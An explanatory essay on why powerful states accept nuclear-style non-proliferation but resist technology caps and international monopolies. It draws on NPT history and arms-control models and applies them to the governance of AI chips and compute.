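# Why powerful states resist technology caps and international monopolies but accept non-proliferation

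## What are the three ways to control a dangerous technology?

States can control a dangerous technology in three broad ways. They can stop it from spreading beyond those who already have it (non-proliferation). They can limit how far anyone, themselves included, may develop it (a technology cap). Or they can place it in one international body and give up the right to build it alone (an international monopoly). States have tried to limit who may develop, own or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and warships, and in recent years governments and researchers have begun to discuss similar limits for artificial intelligence.

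The choice matters most to the country that leads in a technology that could shift the balance of power. That country can press on and hope its lead lasts, but this risks a race in which everybody cuts corners on safety. If it would rather have an agreement, it must decide what to give up, and the three regimes require very different concessions. A powerful state, or great power, here means one that can develop the technology itself and threaten the security of other leading states. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that such states accept non-proliferation more readily because it protects their lead, and fear caps and international monopolies because a rival might cheat or capture the institution.

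### What each regime allows

Two questions separate the regimes: who may hold the technology, and whom does somebody have to watch?

Under non-proliferation, the states that already have the technology keep it. They form a club, and monitoring focuses on exports and on states outside it. The model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues call their extended version NPT+. It adds norms on how club members use the technology and compensation for states that go without it. For AI, the usual tool is export controls on chips, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also discusses securing trained models, algorithms and data.

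Under a technology cap, any state may develop the technology up to a limit. The limit also binds the leading states, so someone has to monitor them. States enforce the cap themselves, through domestic law, export controls and retaliation against violators. A third party may monitor compliance but cannot shut anything down. If an international body does have that power (for instance, if no large AI training run could start without its permission), the regime is international verification. The term "verifiable limits" covers both regimes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as tools or processes that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Responding to violations is a separate matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is one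 existing proposal for verifiable limits, with annotated draft treaty language meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

An international monopoly gives a single international body control of the technology or an essential input to it. Inspectors then only need to check whether a state has any dangerous equipment, not how the state uses it. The idea goes back to a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy, including uranium mines, under an international authority. An AI monopoly might take over the supply chain for advanced chips.

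Emery-Xu and colleagues count one more viable outcome, in which one actor gets so far ahead that it dominates everyone else. They call this "perhaps not unlikely", but nobody has to agree to it, so it falls outside the question of what states will accept.

### Dual use, the security dilemma and compute

Dangerous technologies are hard to control partly because most are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, where researchers used AI techniques to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, many of them predicted to be orders of magnitude more toxic than the nerve agent VX. A government that banned these techniques would also lose the medicines they help develop.

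Nearly everything is dual-use to some degree, so calling a technology dual-use doesn't help a negotiator much. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) uses two measures instead: how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but they are confined to a few isolated places, so someone who inspects a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's forces. Arms control should be least successful where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread. Vaynman and Volpe put drones and cyber weapons in this category. AI seems to fit it well too, since almost all modern systems use the same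 set of algorithms and techniques.

The security dilemma explains how states that want only safety can still end up in a race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a big navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

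Jervis works through the problem as a game in which each side either cooperates (C) or defects (D), with one's own move written first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each state ranks the outcomes

DC > CC > DD > CD

so that its favourite is to arm while the other side disarms, and its nightmare is the reverse. If they play only once, both arm and end up at DD, although both would have preferred CC. In the Stag Hunt the order is

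CC > DC > DD > CD

and here mutual restraint is everybody's first choice. They can miss it all the same, because a player who doubts the other will defect to escape CD. Jervis thought the fear of CD, the cost of being exploited, drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. He also found a British army memorandum of 1903 that ranks outcomes in this way for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain builds alone, or Russia builds alone, or both build and have wasted their money. The possibility that neither might build does not appear.

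Something similar may be happening in AI. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), American and Chinese lawmakers appear to be backing away from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI, as each government tries not to fall behind the other.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. The other main inputs, algorithms and data, are easy to copy and steal, whereas chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Each regime, when applied to AI, therefore tends to become a rule about chips (who may buy them, how much computing may go into one training run, which body owns them). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons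 for AI from nuclear history, and many of them treat chips as the counterpart of uranium. The analogy is limited because chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and because uranium has no equivalent of a trained model that its developer releases and anyone can copy.

### When a regime intervenes, and who enforces it

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort governance schemes into a grid of nine boxes, by when they intervene and who enforces them. A scheme can act on a technology's development, proliferation or deployment, and its enforcers can be subnational (professional bodies, firms), national or international. Non-proliferation acts on proliferation and is enforced by states. States also enforce a technology cap, but it acts earlier, on development. International verification acts on development too, through an international agency. An international monopoly falls under proliferation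 because, like non-proliferation, it determines how many actors hold the technology, though it allows only one rather than a few.

Subnational and national controls are gentler than international ones, but they are poorly suited to stopping governments from building weapons. The best-known subnational precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists agreed on safety measures for recombinant DNA research after a temporary moratorium. It worked because the scientists cared what their colleagues thought of them. A government that expects a decisive military advantage does not care much what others think. National standards, such as the EU's AI Act, suit deployment well enough, because the French lose little if France protects its citizens' privacy and America doesn't. But such differences between countries become dangerous when the rules concern who builds a weapon, and national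 standards sometimes exempt national security work anyway.

When a state wants limits also depends on where it thinks it stands in the race. A state that cannot tell whether it will win has reason to want limits, much as the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own place in society. As it grows surer of winning, it may want less governance, or prefer the kind that keeps others out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that the incentives to join may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state. If so, a great power's preference for non-proliferation should grow with its lead.

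### Why non-proliferation is a different thing from verification

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep their nuclear programmes peaceful, seems not to fit this scheme, because it appears to combine non-proliferation and verification in one system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats them as one system, in which the non-proliferation treaty sets the commitments and the agency monitors them, and presents the pair as a precedent for AI.

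Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that "this example misleads", because the IAEA treats states inside the nuclear club differently from those outside. Outsiders promise not to build the bomb and submit to invasive inspections, while the great powers have kept their arsenals and have never submitted to anything comparable. Their grid still lists the IAEA as a precedent for international verification, which is consistent with this objection because the inspections apply to outsiders. The objection seems right, and it limits what the IAEA example can prove. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* calls the level of control that signatories accepted unprecedented. That is true for states without the bomb, but it is weak evidence about what Washington or Beijing would allow inside its own military data centres.

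### What each regime costs the leader

From the leader's side the regimes compare roughly as follows.

| Regime | What the leader keeps | What it must reveal | What it loses if the regime fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | The technology, and the freedom to improve it | Little: its trade in controlled goods, perhaps its military doctrine | Some exclusivity, as one more state gets the technology |
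| Technology cap | Its own laboratories, and whatever lies below the limit | What its laboratories and data centres are doing, military ones included | Possibly the lead itself, if a rival passed the limit unseen |
| International monopoly | A say in the body and a share of the benefits | Where its key inputs are, such as advanced chips | The means to respond alone, if a rival controls the body |

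A monopoly requires states to give up the most, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues it needs less intrusive monitoring than a cap. A cap leaves the computers where they are, so someone must determine whether each training run is permitted.

The last column is Jervis's cost of being exploited. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that late arrivals matter less, since a tenth nuclear power upsets the balance much less than the first one did. That is true, but the comparison makes non-proliferation look a little better than it is. When only one state has the technology, the failure to worry about is a second state getting it, and a second nuclear power matters much more than a tenth.

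### The claim and its scope

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue briefly that non-proliferation attracts powerful states more easily than other multilateral governance because it reinforces their privileged technological position. Powerful states "tend to fear regimes that limit their power", such as caps and monopolies, "in case their rivals find ways to cheat or capture these institutions". Trager, one of those colleagues, had made the point more bluntly two years earlier in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022). Governments had by then discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva for eight years and found almost no common ground, and he concluded that in general "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

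Both versions of the claim describe a tendency, so one great power accepting one cap would not refute it, though a series of such cases would. The claim is also about what powerful states will accept, not what would be best. The authors think non-proliferation is insufficient if members of the club keep taking risks to outdo each other. They are less consistent about feasibility. In the abstract, they write that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible for AI, but in the closing section they name NPT+ as the most feasible multilateral one. They should probably be held to the more cautious statement.

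The claim has four parts, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support the others.

- Non-proliferation preserves privilege. If so, leading states should be willing to spend money and political capital on keeping others out, friends included.
- Caps invite cheating. What would support this is evidence that leaders turned caps down because they could not check on a rival. That is harder to find than it sounds, because a state that simply wanted the weapon would have refused too, and might well have given the same excuse.
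- Monopolies invite capture. The pairing is a convenience, since a rival could also build in secret outside a monopoly, or capture a verification agency.
- The historical record shows the difference: great powers have built non-proliferation regimes, while no clear case exists of their capping a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. This part matters most. Privilege, cheating and capture are explanations of a pattern, and if the pattern isn't in the record there is nothing for them to explain.

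## Why does non-proliferation attract powerful states?

Emery-Xu and colleagues see five attractions in non-proliferation for powerful states. A leading state wants to keep its lead, and late entrants have little effect. Tracking goods across borders reveals less than inspecting laboratories, export controls can begin without the consent of the states they exclude, and a failure does not leave the leader disarmed. They cover all five in about a page. Nuclear history provides far more evidence on each, and some of it complicates the argument.

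### The five attractions

Non-proliferation mainly preserves a leading state's freedom to use force. In a 2014 article, the political scientist Kroenig tested two explanations of non-proliferation policy against the great powers' behaviour from 1945 to 2000. The first is that states oppose an enemy getting the bomb and worry less when a friend does. The second is power projection, meaning that a state able to send forces into a country opposes that country's bomb, friend or not, because the bomb would make sending them too dangerous. A state that could never have sent forces there loses little, and may even help the programme. The evidence gave some support to both explanations, but significantly more to power projection. On this theory, a superpower should oppose almost every new bomb because it can send forces almost everywhere, while a weaker nuclear state should be more selective.

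The second attraction, that late entrants matter less, also reduces the incentive to cheat. But it is in tension with the first, because if a tenth nuclear power hardly matters, states have little reason to spend anything on stopping it. Part of the reason they still try is that leaders cared about which states got the bomb, not just how many. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed recent scholarship alongside Maddux and Macdonald in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who explained his government's priorities. If India or Pakistan got the bomb, the diplomat argued, this "would not cause any serious international tension", whereas West German nuclear weapons would bring the danger of a third world war. The other part is that even a minor newcomer may set a precedent for more powerful states. A 1992 American planning document, quoted in American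 Affairs, warned that unchecked proliferation "could tempt Germany, Japan, and other industrial powers" to arm.

Monitoring is the third attraction. An exporter already knows what it has sold, so comparing sales records reveals much less than opening a weapons laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a small club has few suspects when something leaks, and that its members can more easily spy on each other. In 1974 the main nuclear exporters agreed on a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspection. This was the first in a network of export rules that strengthened a weak treaty, according to an essay at Bunk, a history site. The arrangement suits sellers because the inspections take place on the buyer's territory. However, export controls don't cover what a country makes at home. South Africa had its own uranium and enrichment plant, and it built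 several bombs before outsiders could confirm that any existed.

The fourth attraction is that non-proliferation doesn't require the consent of the states it targets. The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep advanced Western technology from the Soviet bloc, and Moscow had no vote. Seven Western industrial powers founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and its members also decide among themselves what to restrict. They apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any complete rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Washington likewise began its controls on advanced chips for China without Beijing's consent.

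A leader does need the other suppliers' consent, though, and this is harder to keep. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the speed of proliferation depends partly on competition among sellers. If they form a cartel, fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs, but the cartel is harder to hold together when great powers compete in a multipolar world. The sellers' own firms also work against it. CoCom's members could veto one another's sales, but they dissolved it in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government decides for itself what to license. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Wassenaar, which has 42 members, has a very good reputation, yet they also use it as an example of decay. The pressure to sell grows as the threat recedes, so a regime like this may need the most upkeep when catastrophe looks least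 likely.

Fifth, a leading state keeps its own weapons even if non-proliferation fails. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. This was one of the regime's worst failures, but it did not shrink the American arsenal. Members can also repair the regime after a failure. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. A state that had given up its weapons in exchange for other states' promises would have had much less time to learn from such a failure.

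The first and last of these attractions apply only to a state that already has the technology. A state without it has no lead to preserve, and if the regime fails, that state will lack a weapon that others have.

### How two enemies wrote a treaty

None of this explains why the United States and the Soviet Union built a regime together while aiming missiles at each other. For most of the 1950s, they didn't want to. Ireland and other states were already asking for an agreement that decade, but according to Gibbons (2021), the superpowers took longer to weigh the strategic risks of widespread proliferation.

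In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that already contained the core of the later treaty. It called for states with nuclear weapons not to hand over control of them or pass on the information needed to make them, and for other states not to make or acquire them. The resolution was easy to support because it was not binding and because the United States could still station its weapons in allied countries as long as Americans kept control of them.

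The main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was the nuclear weapons that the United States shared with its NATO allies. The Eisenhower administration began to share some of its nuclear capability after the crises of 1956 and 1957 had shaken the alliance. Nuti accepts that this could be called a non-proliferation policy, since it gave the Europeans a reason not to build their own deterrent. But he adds that it also made them more interested in nuclear weapons, and that by 1960 members of Congress who inspected American bases in Europe found American control over the weapons dangerously weak. The most ambitious plan was the Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying American nuclear missiles and crews from several NATO countries. Although Washington would have kept a veto over firing, Moscow objected to West German sailors serving alongside nuclear missiles and would not sign any treaty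 that allowed it.

The dispute had narrowed by the time the two sides produced drafts in 1965. The American draft, from August, prohibited transfers to the *national* control of a state without nuclear weapons, which would have allowed a jointly run fleet. The Soviet draft, from September, also prohibited transfers through groups of states and any share in owning, controlling or using the weapons. Over the next year the Johnson administration let the Multilateral Force lapse, and by the end of 1966 the negotiators had a formula. Nuclear states would not transfer weapons, or control over them, to anyone, including alliances. The text would not mention American weapons that stayed in Europe under American control, or NATO's joint planning for their use, so both continued.

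In August 1967 the two governments submitted separate but identical drafts in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank. They filled it in the following January. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Both superpowers used inducements and threats to get their own clients to sign.

### What the treaty asks, and of whom

Six of its articles carry the bargain.

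- Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, or help other states in any way to acquire them.
- Article II contains the matching promise from everybody else, not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons.
- Article III requires the members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids every member to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to such states unless safeguards apply there.
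- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for that purpose.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.
- Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

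The last of these determines which states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. The cutoff date had already passed when the superpowers submitted their identical drafts. China, which first tested in October 1964, was the last country to qualify, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. No other state can qualify, whatever it builds. India could join today only as a state without nuclear weapons, so it would have to dismantle its arsenal first, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

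Article III is just as lopsided, because it does not oblige nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian facilities too. The treaty did not require this, and the offer excluded anything with direct significance for national security.

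Only Article VI deals with limits on the nuclear-weapon states' own arsenals, and it is the vaguest of the six, with no deadline, numbers or inspectors. Francis Gavin, a historian of American nuclear policy, doubts in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) that either superpower took Articles IV and VI very seriously. In the same forum, Gheorghe endorses Dane Swango's finding that Article IV required little of Washington, which was already helping with civilian nuclear technology where this served wider American interests and continued to do so. This is fairly strong evidence for the claim about powerful states, because the same governments wrote precise duties for others and a promise to negotiate for themselves into the same document.

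Despite the shared name, the treaty also contains only part of NPT+. It restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, and Article IV offers a form of compensation to states that go without them. But it sets no norms for how the five recognized nuclear states may use their weapons. Nuclear states had to work those out outside the treaty.

### Why they colluded

Scholars used to describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed a discriminatory rule on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that neither the bargain nor the cartel works without the other. They use the word "collusion" rather than "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private and at the expense of particular states, and sometimes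 disguised it.

Roughly, their game-theoretic model assumes that most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than get the bomb along with all their neighbours, so they will comply if they expect their neighbours to comply too. A few states, the spoilers, want the bomb regardless. If nobody stops them, the others no longer expect compliance and begin to reconsider. The superpowers can coerce the spoilers, but this is a heavy burden. Each superpower would like its rival to bear it, or would like its rival to restrain its clients while it quietly arms one of its own. The superpowers therefore need an understanding to share the burden and keep either from exploiting the other.

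A stripped-down version, much simpler than the model itself, shows why the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. Suppose that *k* states insist on the bomb, that coercing each one costs *c*, and that each superpower values stopping the spread at *B*. If they split the bill, enforcement is worthwhile for both when

kc / 2 < B

With three or four spoilers this may well hold, but with thirty it probably doesn't. The bargain keeps *k* small and the cartel deals with the few who remain. There is a second condition. If an armed client is worth *g* to its patron, and losing the other superpower's cooperation would cost the patron *L*, then the patron holds the line only when

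g < L

which is Jervis's problem of mutual restraint again, with clients in place of arms.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change of the 1960s to a shift in what corresponds here to *g*. The superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but each still saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. Then France and China got it and became more difficult allies, and the advantages proved much smaller than they had seemed. To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman documented how the superpowers colluded in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, and compiled a data set of how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. The reactions supported the theory's predictions. The theory also implies that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, contrary to earlier studies.

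Nuti doubts their account of the timing. He argues that Moscow's main worry was always Germany, and that the situation changed in the 1960s because the Soviet Union became able to strike the American homeland. While the United States was safe from attack, it could spread missiles and some control over them around Europe at little risk to itself. Once it was vulnerable, any ally with control over nuclear weapons could drag it into a nuclear war, and both superpowers wanted a settlement in Europe. On this view, non-proliferation was partly a by-product of détente rather than its cause. The Chinese half of Coe and Vaynman's account does seem weak, since Beijing and Moscow were quarrelling openly well before the Chinese test. But the two explanations overlap, because an ally who might start a war is a more alarming kind of difficult ally, and in both accounts leaders turned to non-proliferation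 when sharing began to look dangerous to themselves.

Both accounts also involve only two superpowers. Macdonald asks whether China would want to collude with Washington as the Soviet Union did, and whether the United States will keep paying for enforcement alone. More recently, the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* presents competition between the United States, China and Russia as a threat to the whole system, and *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective.

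### Friends with bombs

Gavin's 2015 article on American "strategies of inhibition" makes the most ambitious case that a leading state will make sacrifices to keep even its friends from acquiring a technology. Drawing on archives and extensive recent historical work, he argues that since 1945 the United States has tried to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons among friends and enemies alike. He considers this a third aim of American grand strategy, as important as containing the Soviet Union and promoting open markets, and often independent of both. The United States used legal tools (treaties and test bans), coercive ones (sanctions and threats) and reassuring ones (alliances and security guarantees). He thinks the world might have many more nuclear states without them.

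The reviewers mostly accept the core of this argument, but Macdonald questions the method. If civilian nuclear aid, tactical weapons on allied soil and plans for a shared nuclear fleet all count as inhibition, it becomes unclear what would not count. Another reviewer, Elisabeth Roehrlich, notes that when the Johnson administration wanted a treaty, it claimed in background papers that every administration since the war had tried to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The papers omitted Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which many people think made proliferation easier.

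The United States did put pressure on some of its friends. The Carter administration pushed West Germany to cancel a nuclear deal it had signed with Brazil in 1975, but West Germany resisted. The United States even used its leverage over Britain, its closest nuclear partner, to protect the American lead in gas centrifuges. Sanctions seem to have mattered too. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* broadly agree that American sanctions worked, and one reads the book as implying that without American policy there would be far more than nine nuclear powers today. The effect of sanctions is hard to see in the historical record, because a government that expects them may never start a programme, and so never be sanctioned.

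Yet leaders have repeatedly helped friendly states with nuclear weapons or tolerated their programmes. The Soviet Union helped China's weapons programme until 1959, and the United States resumed nuclear weapons cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested its own bombs. Washington tried and failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb. Rabinowitz and Miller, in an article that Maddux and Macdonald and their colleagues discuss, found that it then settled for a bargain in which these states would neither test their weapons nor announce them. The model was an understanding between President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister Golda Meir. Rabinowitz and Miller count these bargains as a form of non-proliferation, because a hidden arsenal prompts fewer states to build their own than an open one does.

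That is partly fair, but both superpowers made large concessions on non-proliferation for the sake of other strategic aims. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Washington needed Pakistan, Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that America still objected to the Pakistani nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Moscow resented India's criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and 1968, when it feared that West Germany might follow India's example. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China, so Moscow kept quiet. In *Defending Frenemies*, Jeffrey Taliaferro finds that from Kennedy to the elder Bush, the ultimate aim of American policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan was to contain Soviet influence. This is hard to reconcile with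 Gavin's claim that American efforts to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons were often independent of containment.

Great powers gave up a good deal for non-proliferation, but they set it aside when a rival seemed the more urgent problem. They would presumably abandon caps or monopolies sooner, since both require more of them than non-proliferation does.

### Powerful states, or states already inside?

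France and China fit the theory less well. Both were powerful states with nuclear weapons, and Article IX gave them full privileges from the start, but they stayed outside the treaty until 1992. In 1970, only three of the five nuclear-weapon states were members (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower scheme to preserve a monopoly. At the treaty's first review conference, states without the bomb attacked the lack of progress on disarmament. Gheorghe, in Gavin and colleagues' forum, relates that Chinese vice-premier Ji Dengkui told a Romanian colleague in 1975 that he saw little reason to expect Washington and Moscow to keep their promise to disarm. Citing Henry Kissinger, Ji said the Americans regarded treaties as pieces of paper that one could tear up at any time. France was less hostile, refusing to sign but promising to behave as if it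 had. In practice, it agreed during the 1970s to sell plutonium-extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan, then dropped both sales after American pressure. Kissinger also worked to bring France into the Nuclear Suppliers Group while it was still outside the treaty.

Kroenig's theory helps explain why France and China stayed outside the treaty until 1992. They could send forces to far fewer places than the superpowers could, so a new nuclear state in a distant region did little to limit where they could act. For them the treaty mostly meant fewer export orders or an endorsement of other states' primacy. It would follow that having nuclear weapons is not enough to make a state support non-proliferation, and that it must also be able to send forces to places where new nuclear states would constrain it. But the theory does not fully explain why they joined in 1992. By then the Cold War was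 over, most of the world had joined, and inspectors had just uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, so staying outside had become more embarrassing as well as less useful.

India had fought a border war with China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb two years later. Because India had not tested one before the treaty's cut-off date, the treaty asked it to renounce nuclear weapons permanently while recognising China's. Indian diplomats called the treaty discriminatory because it stopped new states from acquiring weapons but let existing arsenals grow, and because inspectors would visit only the states without weapons. Their reading of Articles III, VI and IX was correct. West Germany could also have built a bomb and complained at length, but it eventually signed, with American protection and American troops to rely on.

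India's later conduct is more telling. It tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that refuse full inspections. India has since joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological exports, and has applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It still rejects the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the one agreement that would require it to disarm. China changed in a similar way. It once denounced the treaty, but it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and has since blocked India's entry on the ground that India has not signed the treaty.

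These few countries can't settle the matter, and each had other reasons for what it did, but support for non-proliferation seems to follow a state's position in the regime more closely than its power. India came to favor export controls without becoming a superpower, once it had the bomb and was confident that nobody would make it give the bomb up. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim therefore holds best for powerful states that are already in the club and have the most to lose from new members. To a powerful state that is still behind and doubts that the others will let it in, non-proliferation can look like a cap that applies only to itself.

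## Why do powerful states fear cheating under a cap?

A technology cap would meet India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the leading states would accept the same limit as everybody else. But each of them would have to rely on its rivals to respect it. Most agreements between countries survive some cheating because the injured side can retaliate. If one country breaks a trade deal, its partner can raise tariffs the next year, and that prospect deters most cheating. A cap on a decisive weapon is more fragile, because a single undetected violation could let a state disarm its rival, or dictate terms to it, before the rival has anything to retaliate with.

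Under a cap, unlike under non-proliferation, the state that cheats may be the leading state's most dangerous rival, and the leading state has agreed not to build what it would need to respond.

### Five questions about any cap

A verification regime, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, has to catch forbidden work early enough for other states to stop it before it shifts the balance of power. They list five things that anyone proposing such a regime must examine. A cautious state might put them as questions:

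- Time to discovery: how long could a rival work in secret before anybody noticed?
- Time to breakout: how long would the rival need to get from apparent compliance to the forbidden capability?
- Ability to disrupt: could other states stop the programme between its discovery and the breakout?
- Position after a collapse: if the regime failed, would the state find itself ahead of its rivals or behind them?
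- The path to the regime: could the state get from today's situation to a working cap without a period in which it had stopped and its rivals had not?

Discovery, disruption and breakout fit into a single line:

time to discovery + time to disrupt < time to breakout

Suppose a weapon takes 24 months to build and inspectors would notice after six. Other states then have 18 months to respond. If the weapon takes five months, the same inspectors would notice a month after it was finished.

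Great powers would find it especially hard to disrupt each other's illegal programmes. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states would need confidence that they could stop such a programme, by conventional means if necessary. That may be feasible against a small country, but an air strike on a nuclear-armed one could start a nuclear war. A great power would probably have to rely instead on restarting its own programme if the cap collapsed, and it would start well behind the cheat if its scientists had taken other jobs and its factories had closed.

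For the same reason, limiting a weapon's development is riskier than limiting its deployment. A state with a weapon in storage can answer a rival's deployment fairly quickly, but building up a research and testing programme takes much longer, and development is also harder to see.

Doubts of this kind are as old as nuclear arms control. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, considered a system in which states kept their own programmes and inspectors policed them. It unanimously rejected this system as offering "no prospect of security", partly for technical reasons and partly because earlier proposals had, in its view, paid too little attention to national rivalry.

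### Why more inspection can destroy a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states seldom agree to arms control, because a government can prove it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. The paper's explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy attack.

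They model this as a game between state A, which monitors, and state B, which might arm. Each round goes as follows.

1. A either acts against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. War, limited strikes, sanctions and an arms build-up all count as acting.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects A's offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
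3. If B has accepted, it decides whether to invest in arms at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*, and a success becomes public at once.
4. If the investment fails, A notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open. A can miss an attempt but never sees one that did not happen. The next round then begins.

Without a deal, B arms whenever the expected gain is worth the cost, and A either puts up with it or responds with war or an arms race. All of this wastes resources, so the two could share a surplus *S* if they agreed to avoid it. In a deal, A gives B better terms for as long as it does not catch B arming. Both sides value the next round slightly less than the present one, by a factor *δ* just below 1. If B keeps its doors closed, a deal is possible when

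δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where *G* is how much better off B would be with its new weapons than after A had caught and punished it. The right-hand side is B's expected profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the surplus that B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because it works and everybody sees the result or because it fails and A notices. The condition sets a minimum for *τ*. If A's spies and satellites can reach that minimum on their own, B need not admit anyone.

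If they can't, B has to open up. This raises *τ*, but it also improves A's prospects in a conflict, since A now knows more about what B has and where it is. A deal must therefore satisfy a further condition:

1 + δW(A, open) − k + δ[λW(B, armed) + (1 − λ)V(B, no deal)] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is everything the two states could share if the peace lasted forever. The left-hand side adds up what each could get by breaking the deal. *W(A, open)* is what A would gain from starting a conflict while B is open to inspectors. The remaining terms are B's return from shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, plus the 1 that the two share in the current round. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will satisfy both states.

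More inspection raises *W(A, open)*, so it can satisfy the first condition but break the second. A needs enough inspection to be sure that B is complying, while B needs inspection to be limited enough that it can be sure A won't use what it has learned. If the minimum A needs is more than the maximum B can accept, no deal is possible, and adding inspectors only makes B more nervous.

If inspection would expose no secrets, states can accept as much of it as a deal requires. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal then always exists, however tempting it is to cheat and even if detection is imperfect. If one side would notice a violation immediately, for example, the violation only returns both sides to where they would have been without a deal, and they have saved the cost of arming in the meantime. Emery-Xu and colleagues' claim that great powers reject caps because rivals might cheat therefore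 seems incomplete, since great powers must also be unwilling to accept the inspection that would catch the cheating.

This reasoning has a weak point when the monitoring state is itself under the cap. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but a violation returns both to their starting positions only if the honest side can resume work at the pace it could have kept up without the cap. A leader that has disbanded its laboratories may not be able to do that.

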